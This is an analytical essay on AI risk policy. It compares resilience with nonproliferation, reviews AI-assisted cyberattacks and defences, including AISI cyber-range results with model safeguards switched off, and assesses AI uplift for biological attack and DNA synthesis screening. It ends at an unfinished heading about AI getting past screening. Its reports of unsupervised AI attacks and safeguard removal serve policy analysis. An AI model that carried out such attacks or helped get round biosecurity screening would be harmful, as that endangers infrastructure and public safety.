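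This is a good reason not to rely on a model's refusals, though Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they can obstruct casual attackers. The argument is also weaker when a request reveals its purpose. For example, a model can easily detect that something is wrong when a user asks how to cause a blackout in a particular city.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same downstream defences to protect against misaligned AI. Toner is less hopeful and limits her argument for adaptation buffers to misuse, because societies have a lot of experience with people misusing new tools but none with machines more capable than humans.

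### Resilience or nonproliferation?

Narayanan and Kapoor divide measures that build resilience into four kinds:

- Protecting society generally, including democracy, the free press and fair labour markets.
- Building the knowledge and institutions that defence requires, for example through research on AI risks, transparency rules for developers and more technical experts in government.
- Preparing in ways that help whatever happens to AI, such as early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and incentives for software makers to use AI in defence.
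- Spreading power over AI, through competition, open-weight releases, wide access for defenders and several regulators instead of one.

They think people who disagree about AI should be able to support the first three. They want governments to pursue the fourth cautiously and be ready to change course.

"AI as Normal Technology" rejects nonproliferation for two main reasons. First, nonproliferation is very hard to enforce, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, training keeps getting cheaper and criminals can ignore licensing rules. Second, it creates single points of failure. Computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many people used Microsoft Windows, and a flaw in a dominant AI model could similarly affect every product built on it. A society that relied on keeping models secret would also be badly prepared for a leak.

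The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) argues that nuclear nonproliferation was enormously costly but at least partly enforceable, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed kept falling. Eventually the authorities would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She thinks AI is similar because the computing power needed for a given capability keeps falling. A government might be able to track the few companies training the most advanced models, but permanently stopping everyone else from reaching a fixed level of ability would require more and more surveillance.

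Supporters of restriction can reply that resilience takes time and that nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released. In the worked example, each month of delay removes a month of exposure if defenders keep working at the same speed. If a single attack could kill millions, even a short delay might be very valuable.

### Do the two approaches conflict?

Özcan and colleagues try to combine them. They propose that developers release a model's parameters only after showing that the release is safe enough. Most models could remain open, but for more dangerous ones, developers could give vetted researchers access, much as medical databases do, or let people experiment without downloading the parameters. Özcan and colleagues also want governments to set up incident reporting, rehearse attacks and teach people what AI can do. They write that this preparation must "reinforce, not replace"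 efforts to govern AI.

Much of this is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's list. Incident reporting and better-informed officials would help whether or not releases are limited. Toner, despite the title of her essay, also supports a limited delay before strong models become openly available. The disagreement is about whether a delay would slow defenders as well as attackers.

Suppose keeping a model closed for 3 more months lengthens the buffer from 8 months to 11, but denies defenders a tool they need, which lengthens their response from 14 months to 18. The exposed period then grows from 6 months to 7. Defenders already use open-weight models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's model broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026). Restricted early access, as in Anthropic's Project Glasswing,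 is meant to avoid this problem by giving defenders the model first, but somebody has to decide which defenders to include.

A delay also lasts only until one capable developer decides not to wait. Özcan and colleagues describe how Anthropic warned in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published the weights of a model that scored higher on general benchmarks. The White House has introduced a voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of some closed models, but according to The Next Web, it reportedly doesn't yet cover open-weight ones.

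Özcan and colleagues go further than a delay and say that developers should never release a model if they can't do so safely. As training gets cheaper, governments would have to enforce that rule against more and more developers, including some in countries that reject it. Toner's objection to permanent nonproliferation applies here. A delay of several months that binds only the few companies able to train the strongest models is much easier to justify, as long as defenders can use those models during the delay.

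## Has a head start for defenders worked in computer security?

In April 2026 Anthropic had a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave it first to selected defenders instead of releasing it to everyone. Software makers then fixed flaws at a record rate, and for several months attacks did not rise to match. They have risen since September, mostly through old, well-known weaknesses.

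### Why AI might favour defenders

The offence-defence balance is how easily attackers succeed relative to the resources defenders need to stop them. Software makers can search their own code before anyone else sees it, and a single fix can protect every user. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on these two advantages when they predict that AI will help defenders find flaws first. Fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs to see what makes it crash, is an encouraging precedent. Attackers use it too, but the makers of the main browsers and operating systems run it constantly on their own code.

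AI could also help once software is in use. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which presents joint work with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), lists three uses: strengthening systems in advance, detecting and investigating intrusions, and automating responses.

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that when attackers and defenders both invest more, the growth can help attackers at first and defenders later. For example, when two armies are small, the defender can't guard all of a long border, so the attacker can find a gap. Once the armies are large enough to cover the whole border, further growth helps the defender.

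A simple model shows how the same thing could happen in software. Suppose a program has N flaws, and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability p. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is

N × p × (1 − p).

With 100 flaws, the attacker has 9 usable ones when p is 10 per cent, 25 when it is 50 per cent, 9 again when it is 90 per cent, and about 1 when it is 99 per cent. AI raises p for both sides, so it could make software less safe for some years and much safer after that.

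But this assumes that defenders install every fix before an attacker strikes. If they manage that for only a fraction f of the flaws they find, the number becomes

N × p × (1 − f × p).

With f at one half, the attacker has about 38 usable flaws when p is 50 per cent and about 50 when p is 90 per cent. As p rises, the number eventually falls only if f is above one half. Better searching therefore helps defenders in the long run only if they install most of their fixes in time.

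The model also treats the number of flaws as fixed, though programmers add new ones whenever they write code. And it assumes that attackers and defenders search independently, but if they use similar AI models they will tend to find the same flaws. This overlap favours whoever searches first, which is probably the best argument for a head start.

But computer security involves more than finding flaws. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, predicts that if both sides have comparable tools, the advantage will move to areas where people still add something, such as niche skills, attacks on physical equipment and the use of insiders. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists dozens of features of cyber conflict, including that attackers can quickly rebuild their capabilities and that a successful defence doesn't discourage them.

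### Why attackers may find AI easier to use

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, made the opposite case in September. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Chismon began with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political.

An attacker's tool gets a clear sign of whether its attack worked, but defensive work often has no such sign. A week with no alerts may mean that the defences held, that nobody attacked, or that an intruder is inside undetected.

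Mistakes also tend to hurt defenders more than attackers. An attacker usually loses little when an attack fails, but defenders work on live systems, where a bad fix or an overly strict firewall rule can cause the disruption they were trying to prevent. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it. He adds that some company boards would be almost as angry about a botched defence that shut down their systems as about an attack.

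His argument applies much more to organisations that run software than to companies that write it. A company searching its own code gets a clear signal, because it can check whether a suspected flaw really lets an attacker in, and it can test the fix on a copy. A hospital or a bank has to install that fix on machines that people are using, alongside old programs that nobody fully understands. So Chismon and the optimists can both be right, and installation would then be the slow step.

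The NCSC is building an AI system called Cyber Shield to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure. It has also published a framework for judging which defensive tasks an organisation can safely automate, based partly on how predictable an action is and whether it can be reversed. But Chismon says that organisations cannot yet rely on automated defence and should keep improving their security in the traditional way.

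### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April. The company gave early access to Microsoft, Apple, Google and dozens of other organisations that maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, and Anthropic said the model could turn flaws unknown to a program's makers into working attacks. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

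At the time of the announcement, Anthropic said maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1 per cent of the flaws, and it withheld the details of the rest.

AISI tested the model on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended company network. AISI reported that a later version of the model completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The later version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI noted that its estimate of what the best AI can do can change with a later version of the same model. Defenders who watch only for new model names could miss such a jump.

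The security company AISLE soon questioned whether Mythos Preview was far ahead. It reported that small open-weight models, when given the relevant pieces of code, could recognise some of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. This raised the possibility that attackers already had much of the ability Anthropic was withholding. But recognising a flaw in a short passage is far easier than finding it among millions of lines. AISLE's result suggests that small models can help a skilled person who knows where to look, but it is weaker evidence that they could have replaced Mythos Preview.

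Other developers were close behind. The RUSI commentary notes that OpenAI had introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, and that China's 360 Digital Security Group had reported significant progress with its own system for finding vulnerabilities. It treats Mythos Preview as one example of a kind of capability that is likely to spread. Glasswing could therefore give defenders extra time, but how much would also depend on other developers.

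### Record repairs and a quiet summer

In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI could transform both attack and defence within months. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security tests. Martin reports that most of them used basic methods, such as reusing passwords or keys that someone had left exposed.

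By late September, software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates for months, and nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. The pace kept increasing. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Microsoft's monthly update in October fixed about 1,400 security flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. The developers of Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core that month.

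Supporters of a head start would have hoped for these results, but the record does not show how many attacks there would have been without Glasswing. Criminals may have been slow to adopt the new tools for other reasons. The number of fixes is also weak evidence of how many flaws remain. In the model above, defenders should start to find fewer flaws once they have found nearly all of them. A record number of repairs in October suggests that they had not reached that point, or that new tools were still revealing flaws that earlier ones could not find.

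### Attacks rise in the autumn

On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers used software that lets AI agents carry out an attack, which security professionals had developed to test their clients' defences. They combined it with cheap open-weight models, or with access to closed models bought from illegal resellers, which shortens the adaptation buffer. One such program was reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

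This history illustrates a difficulty with the idea of an offence-defence balance. A commentary for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, argues that offence and defence in cyberspace are nearly impossible to tell apart, which makes the balance very hard to measure. For example, a program that tests a company's defences by attacking them becomes an offensive tool when someone uses it without the company's permission.

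According to the NCSC, AI agents work faster than human attackers, search more thoroughly, learn from failures immediately and cost little to run on many targets. They are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now, but the agency warned that future tools might be stealthier.

According to VandeHei and Allen's *Trust, but prepare* (2026), the main finding of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published on 16 November 2026, was that Google had for the first time identified attackers using AI to find weaknesses and launch attacks with no human in the loop. This is direct evidence against the version of the limitation argument in which AI can't complete an attack without supervision. It is weaker evidence about catastrophe, because an unsupervised attack on an easy target is much less difficult than a coordinated attack on a country's power supply.

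The timing fits the idea that restricted access had held attackers back. Anthropic estimates that models comparable to Mythos Preview at building attacks had arrived by early September, and the NCSC dates the rise to that month. But the NCSC also said that the new tools didn't let typical attackers do anything they couldn't do before. Ready-made software and low prices may explain the rise better than the arrival of any particular model.

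Recognising the rise also took time. According to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, when the NCSC launched its annual report on 3 November, experts had still not seen an increase in exploitation to match the number of flaws being discovered. Three weeks later the agency dated a rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. The two statements may concern different things, since one is about how often attackers exploit flaws and the other is about whether AI helped them. Even so, a defender who waited for public confirmation before acting could have lost nearly three months.

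### The cost of haste

Repairing software quickly is also risky. Suppose each fix has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disrupting something important. An organisation that installs 170 fixes in a month has about a 16 per cent chance of at least one disruption. If it installs 1,400, the chance is about 75 per cent, and higher still if staff are too busy to test each fix properly.

Forlini (2026), in *A failure of implementation*, reports that Bank of America had 3,000 of its own staff repairing flaws that Mythos had exposed. The bank disclosed in October that it had hired 1,000 contractors to help them.

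In mid-November a series of American systems failed within about a week. Microsoft's email service went down on the 12th, and the aviation regulator halted flights nationwide on the 13th. Customers of several large banks could not use their accounts, Apple Pay stopped working, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects government networks, lost an internal network for classified information. Many people suspected a cyberattack, but officials denied it. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes the Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, as 98 per cent certain that it was not one.

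The failures had different causes, and the evidence for some is much better than for others:

- **Email.** Microsoft (2026) published an incident report that blames a hidden defect in the way it had configured Windows for its email service. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from another service had moved to the same servers, and it was the busiest part of the North American day. The servers could normally have coped with all three, but the defect made them stop responding.
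- **Flights.** The government said that engineers had been replacing old copper wires with fibre-optic cable, and that the resulting network problem overwhelmed older equipment.
- **Bank of America.** Its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, publicly blamed recent glitches on security repairs prompted by AI, according to Betz (2026), in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*.
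- **Other banks and the NSA.** Three unnamed people told *The Washington Sun* that bank executives and NSA officials had privately given Congress the same explanation. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, also linked botched fixes to both.

Crosscheck's fact check *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress* (2026) called the *Sun*'s account misleading because public explanations from the aviation regulator, JPMorgan and the NSA contradicted it. It rated the broader claim, that AI-driven repairs had caused the whole wave, as unproven. That rating still looks right. But the fact check came out six days before Betz reported Moynihan's remarks, and a chief executive speaking on the record about his own bank is better evidence than three anonymous sources. Rushed repairs probably caused some of the bank failures and may have caused the NSA's.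 The two largest failures have official explanations that don't involve AI.

Bad updates caused problems before AI was finding many flaws. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. A defender's mistake can spread to everyone who trusts that defender, causing simultaneous failures that an attacker would find very hard to arrange. None of the failures in November was a catastrophe, but they are a reason not to assume that faster repair has no downsides.

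Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that the disruption was a phase organisations have to go through. He expects the number of newly discovered flaws to peak and then fall as developers fix the underlying problems. He argued that closing a cracked bridge for repairs is disruptive, but less so than letting it collapse. The fall he expects is the later, defensive part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve. It is a reasonable hope for a widely used program with people paid to maintain it, but less reasonable for the equipment in a small water company, where there may be nobody to install the fix, or for old products whose makers have gone out of business.

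### Old weaknesses and a harder test

NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), the November post that announced the rise, was fairly reassuring. None of the weaknesses attackers were exploiting was new, and good practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

One can read this as support for the adaptation argument. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that existing defences against human attackers would also work against attackers who use AI, and so far they mostly have. The finding also suggests that Glasswing protected what it was meant to protect. Attackers were not, as far as the NCSC could tell, using a stockpile of newly discovered flaws. (The agency mostly learns of attacks that somebody has noticed, so a careful group with a secret flaw could be missing from its evidence.)

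But the same finding counts against the third premise of the adaptation argument, that experience leads people to build defences. Organisations had years of experience with these weaknesses and left them in place. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said the weaknesses had been "tolerated for far too long". In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC blamed "tech on the cheap" and warned that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

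Tolerating a weakness may have made financial sense when attackers were unlikely to find it. If a break-in would cost a firm £1 million and had a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, the expected loss was £10,000 a year, and few firms would spend £50,000 a year to avoid it. If AI raises the chance to 20 per cent, the expected loss rises to £200,000 a year, and the same defence is worth buying. Firms that act on this calculation will adapt without anyone telling them to. But they count only their own losses, and when a hospital or a power company fails, most of the harm falls on other people. Such organisations may therefore spend too little on defence even after the risk has become obvious.

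A week after its November post, the NCSC published a more urgent one, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It followed a new result from AISI on a range called Zero Energy, which AISI had built to be much harder than The Last Ones. Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its network has three separate sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automated protection on its machines, and AISI did not deliberately leave a way in. The models started with a connection to the network but no password, and had to gain administrative control of the research section.

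*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models succeeded in every run they completed on this cyber range, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). That is enough to put its true success rate on the range above about 78 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The median run took 15.4 hours, longer than the five in that headline, and cost $168, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). The models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

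AISI attached many qualifications to the result:

- It had switched off the models' safeguards.
- No person or AI system was watching the network and responding to intrusions.
- Some of Windows' own protections were off because they did not work well in the simulation.
- The software lacked the most recent security fixes.
- A mistake in setting up the network gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.
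- The network was small and used no cloud services, unlike those of most organisations.

The lack of active defenders is probably the most important of these, because the NCSC finds current AI attacks noisy and easy to detect. An alert security team might have cut off the models' access within the first hour. But AISI did not measure what a skilled person could do with the same models, and many organisations have nobody watching their networks at night.

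The two NCSC posts are compatible. In November the agency described attacks that had already happened, mostly with cheap models against neglected systems. In December it responded to what the best models could do to a much better defended network. If open-weight models remain about five months behind the best models, attackers could have one as good as GPT-6.2 Astra by the spring of 2027, and they could remove any safeguards it had. Good practice may then stop a smaller share of attacks than it did in the autumn.

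The recommended response is nevertheless mostly familiar. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the December advice as exposing fewer systems to the internet and installing fixes within hours. Exposing fewer systems is cheap and carries little risk. Installing fixes within hours leaves little time to test them, which seems to be how some of the banks got into trouble. An organisation can reduce the conflict between speed and testing by keeping spare systems, trying each fix on a few machines first and making sure it can undo the change, but these measures cost money that neglectful organisations have so far chosen not to spend.

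### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them, protects banking, software updates and most internet traffic. A weakness in a widely used method can be much harder to repair than a mistake in one program, because it affects every product that relies on the method, and the method may have to be replaced in all of them.

Replacing a weak security method is slow even when everyone agrees it is necessary. In 2005 cryptographers showed that SHA-1, a common method for checking that a file is unaltered, was weaker than it should be. In 2017 researchers produced two different files that gave the same SHA-1 result. The US standards agency has given federal bodies until the end of 2030 to stop using SHA-1, 25 years after the first warning.

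In November Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two such weaknesses in RSA with 1,024-bit keys (Digg, *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA*, 2026). One gets round older protections on digital signatures, and the other makes it easier to break many keys together. Under US standards, federal agencies were to stop creating signatures with keys of that length by the end of 2013. Anyone still vulnerable has therefore ignored the advice for more than a decade, much like the organisations in the NCSC's November post.

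Anthropic and OpenAI have handled their own findings more secretively. In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, they said they had told the US government about the weaknesses they found, had restricted access to the findings, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the NSA had asked both companies to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies did not announce a pause.

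As with Glasswing, defenders hear before the public does, but far fewer people can act on the information. Software makers can't replace a method they don't know is weak, but if the companies named it, they would give attackers a target while nearly everyone was still using it. Anyone who has recorded encrypted messages can also decrypt them once an attack becomes available, and no later repair will make those messages secret again.

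The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Her objection is strong, because if one AI model found these weaknesses, a rival's may find them too, and the restrictions apply only to the two companies that adopted them. How long the weaknesses stay secret depends on how far ahead those companies' unreleased models are, which outsiders can't judge. If the lead is only several months, as it has been for hacking ability, defenders would need to start replacing the weakest methods well before the details become public, and even then most of the work would remain unfinished when the details came out.

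## Are defences against AI-assisted biological attack keeping up?

Biology is the hardest case for both arguments. Someone who wants to black out a country has to break into many networks, but a contagious pathogen spreads by itself after a single release. The argument that AI is too limited therefore has to hold for the most skilled attackers as well as typical ones. The argument that society will adapt depends on people learning while the damage is still small, and an outbreak may not stay small for long enough.

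Biological defences also take longer to build than software fixes. Covid-19 vaccines arrived faster than any before them, yet nearly 11 months passed between the publication of the virus's genome in January 2020 and Britain's authorisation of the first vaccine to complete a large trial. By then the official death toll was about 1.5 million. Recent estimates put the adaptation buffer in computer security at around five to seven months. In biology, that would be too little time to produce a vaccine, even if people knew which pathogen to prepare for.

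Biological weapons have always been hard to make. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried in the early 1990s and failed, despite having plenty of money and trained scientists. AI would greatly increase the risk if it removed the difficulties that stopped groups like this.

### Early studies of uplift

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) traces the worry about AI-assisted biological attack to a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which chatbots named candidate pandemic pathogens within an hour. But much of the information chatbots give about pathogens is also on the internet, so researchers began to measure uplift, which is how much a chatbot adds to what a person could do with other available tools.

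RAND, an American research organisation, published a study in 2024 in which teams posing as attackers planned biological attacks, some with only the internet and others with a language model as well. The plans made with AI were not significantly more viable, meaning that any difference was small enough to be due to chance. OpenAI tested 100 people and found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild improvement, which was also not significant. Both studies used models from 2023, and neither involved laboratory work.

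In 2025 the Virology Capabilities Test made such results look out of date. It covers practical problems in virology, such as why an experiment has gone wrong, and excludes explicitly hazardous material. According to Chan and colleagues, the best model answered 43.8 per cent of the questions correctly, while virologists scored 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities. The virologists' low score mostly shows that the questions are hard. In practice, a virologist who is stuck can ask a colleague or run the experiment again, and a good answer is only one part of making an experiment work.

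Anthropic activated stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not established that the model gave dangerous uplift to people with basic technical training, but said it could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models. The safeguards included filters that block a narrow range of dangerous requests and better protection against theft of the model's parameters. Acting before the risk was established was sensible, because a proper laboratory trial takes much longer than the few months between models.

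### A trial in a real laboratory

The best evidence so far comes from such a trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. They randomly gave 77 access to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

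The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours. They attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that isn't known to cause disease. They received training only in safety and in how to use a language model, and they had to work out which materials they needed. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

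The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

The trial could easily have missed a real effect of AI, because so few people finished. The researchers calculated that it had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. At the top of that range, AI would have raised the success rate from 6.6 to about 17 per cent.

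Other measures mostly favoured the group with AI. In that group, 68.8 per cent kept human cells growing, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks put the typical improvement at about 1.4 times, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

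Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected far more participants to finish, 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group, so they overestimated both the novices and the models.

Results were very different for problems that could be solved on a computer, without a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices spent up to 13 hours on such problems. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores were available.

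New models are still given written tests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers two of them. One consists of the text-only questions from the Virology Capabilities Test, on which experts scored 21.1 per cent. The other is about pathogens that biosecurity experts chose because they might be used as weapons. Both measure what a model knows, so a high score wouldn't show that a beginner could do the laboratory work with the model's help.

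### Why good answers may not help a beginner

Test questions written by experts include the technical terms and relevant details, but a beginner with a failed experiment may not know which details matter, what to ask next or whether the answer is wrong. Zhang found that language models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. In the laboratory trial, people who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, and 40 per cent of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work.

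Some laboratory skills are also tacit, learned by watching and practising and hard to put into words. Examples include handling tiny volumes of liquid accurately, keeping samples free of contamination and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. The AI group's confidence in the models fell between weeks two and eight, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

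But tacit skill doesn't explain the trial's results very well. Growing cells was supposed to be difficult because it depends on hands-on skill, yet more than half of the people with only the internet managed it. Participants had much more trouble with a task in which the models had to analyse genetic sequences, and the models often got this wrong. AI has improved quickly at this kind of computer work since 2025. At least part of the barrier may therefore have been a limitation of mid-2025 models, which a newer model could remove even if users' hands-on skill didn't improve.

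### How long could the gap last?

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do. The trial ended in August 2025 and the results appeared in February 2026. The models it tested are now several generations old, and people are also getting better at using AI.

Machines may take over some of the manual work. Chan and colleagues describe experiments in which OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote instructions that correctly directed a liquid-handling robot, and a robotic system that looked after cells about as well as people do. They also cite a recent analysis arguing that biologists have long overstated the importance of tacit skill. But robots need a laboratory, and their owners can control who uses them.

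The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of completing one project from start to finish. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks or recruit someone with experience.

Attackers with some training or resources may also be a greater concern than novices. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training in biology could gain more from AI than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Such people far outnumber expert virologists. An organised group can pool its members' skills and equipment, and even a modest gain could matter for a state that already has specialists. A trial of novices therefore offers little reassurance about the attackers closest to succeeding.

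### Is this an AI risk at all?

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the risk of biological weapons is real and that terrorists will probably find some use for language models. But they argue that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, since information about such weapons is already online. They generally favour defences downstream of the model, such as restricting access to dangerous materials and equipment, because these work wherever the attacker gets advice. They add that governments have long spent too little on preventing pandemics, so it would be good if fear of AI made them spend more.

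The laboratory trial gives this view some support, because people with only the internet completed the core tasks about as often as people with AI. Removing dangerous knowledge from a model is also unreliable. The makers of Evo 2, a model that generates DNA sequences, trained it without data on viruses that infect people, but other researchers later restored some of the missing ability. Chan and colleagues cite a survey in which 61.5 per cent of the AI biology tools classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source, so nobody can withdraw them.

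But this argument rests on the assumption that AI only gives advice. AI can also design new biological molecules. Physical barriers such as locks would still work, but one of the most important controls in biology works by checking for matches against a list of known threats, and it could miss a molecule that AI has redesigned.

### Who has to screen DNA orders?

Laboratories routinely send a genetic sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and posts it to them. Screening software compares each order with sequences from known pathogens and toxins. If something matches, the company checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Screening is useful because making the DNA is the step that turns a design on a computer into a physical object.

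Screening became a binding requirement very slowly. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) starts its history in 2006, when someone bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a company that had not adequately vetted the buyer. The US government published voluntary guidance in 2010. A 2024 framework tied federal research funding to buying from companies that screen, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement within 90 days.

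The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months after that deadline. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security nonprofit, explains it in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders and use software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. New machines that make DNA inside a laboratory must refuse any job that approved software hasn't authorised. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

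The policy is much stronger than the one it replaced, which relied largely on companies vouching for themselves. But it will not be in full force until October 2027, 21 years after the smallpox purchase. It also doesn't cover laboratories that take no federal money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* puts their share of US research on human pathogens at about a quarter. A later president could revise the policy without Congress.

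*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports several scientists' comments to *Science* on the new US rules for synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but was unsure whether NIST would get the money to do the work. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said the policy would make misuse harder, and hoped it would lead companies to screen all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that it applies only in the United States and that synthetic DNA is not the only route to a dangerous pathogen.

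Other countries are mostly further behind:

- Britain published guidance in October 2024, but it is voluntary.
- The European Union has proposed mandatory screening, with fines of up to 5 per cent of a company's annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect its adoption in 2027.
- New Zealand has a bill that would require screening, but it has stalled over an unrelated dispute about genetic modification.
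- China has no national policy, though large suppliers such as BGI have joined an industry group whose members promise to screen.

American rules still affect companies well beyond the United States. American buyers account for 30 to 40 per cent of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, and foreign companies that want their business have to comply. Mehta and Hopkins think that rules covering the whole US market could reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders.

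Such rules have unusually broad support. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of companies that make synthetic DNA in signing an open letter asking for mandatory screening. A letter from the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) quotes the signatories' warning that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons may "meaningfully erode". Both houses of Congress have bipartisan bills, but neither bill has become law.

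Partial coverage protects less than it seems to, because customers can choose their suppliers. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder that also helped to pay for the laboratory trial. The funder wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, 90 per cent to spot dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and enough secrecy that an attacker can't easily tell which suppliers are weak. Meeting the first two targets without the third could still leave a determined buyer with plenty of weak suppliers to choose from.

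### When AI got past the screening

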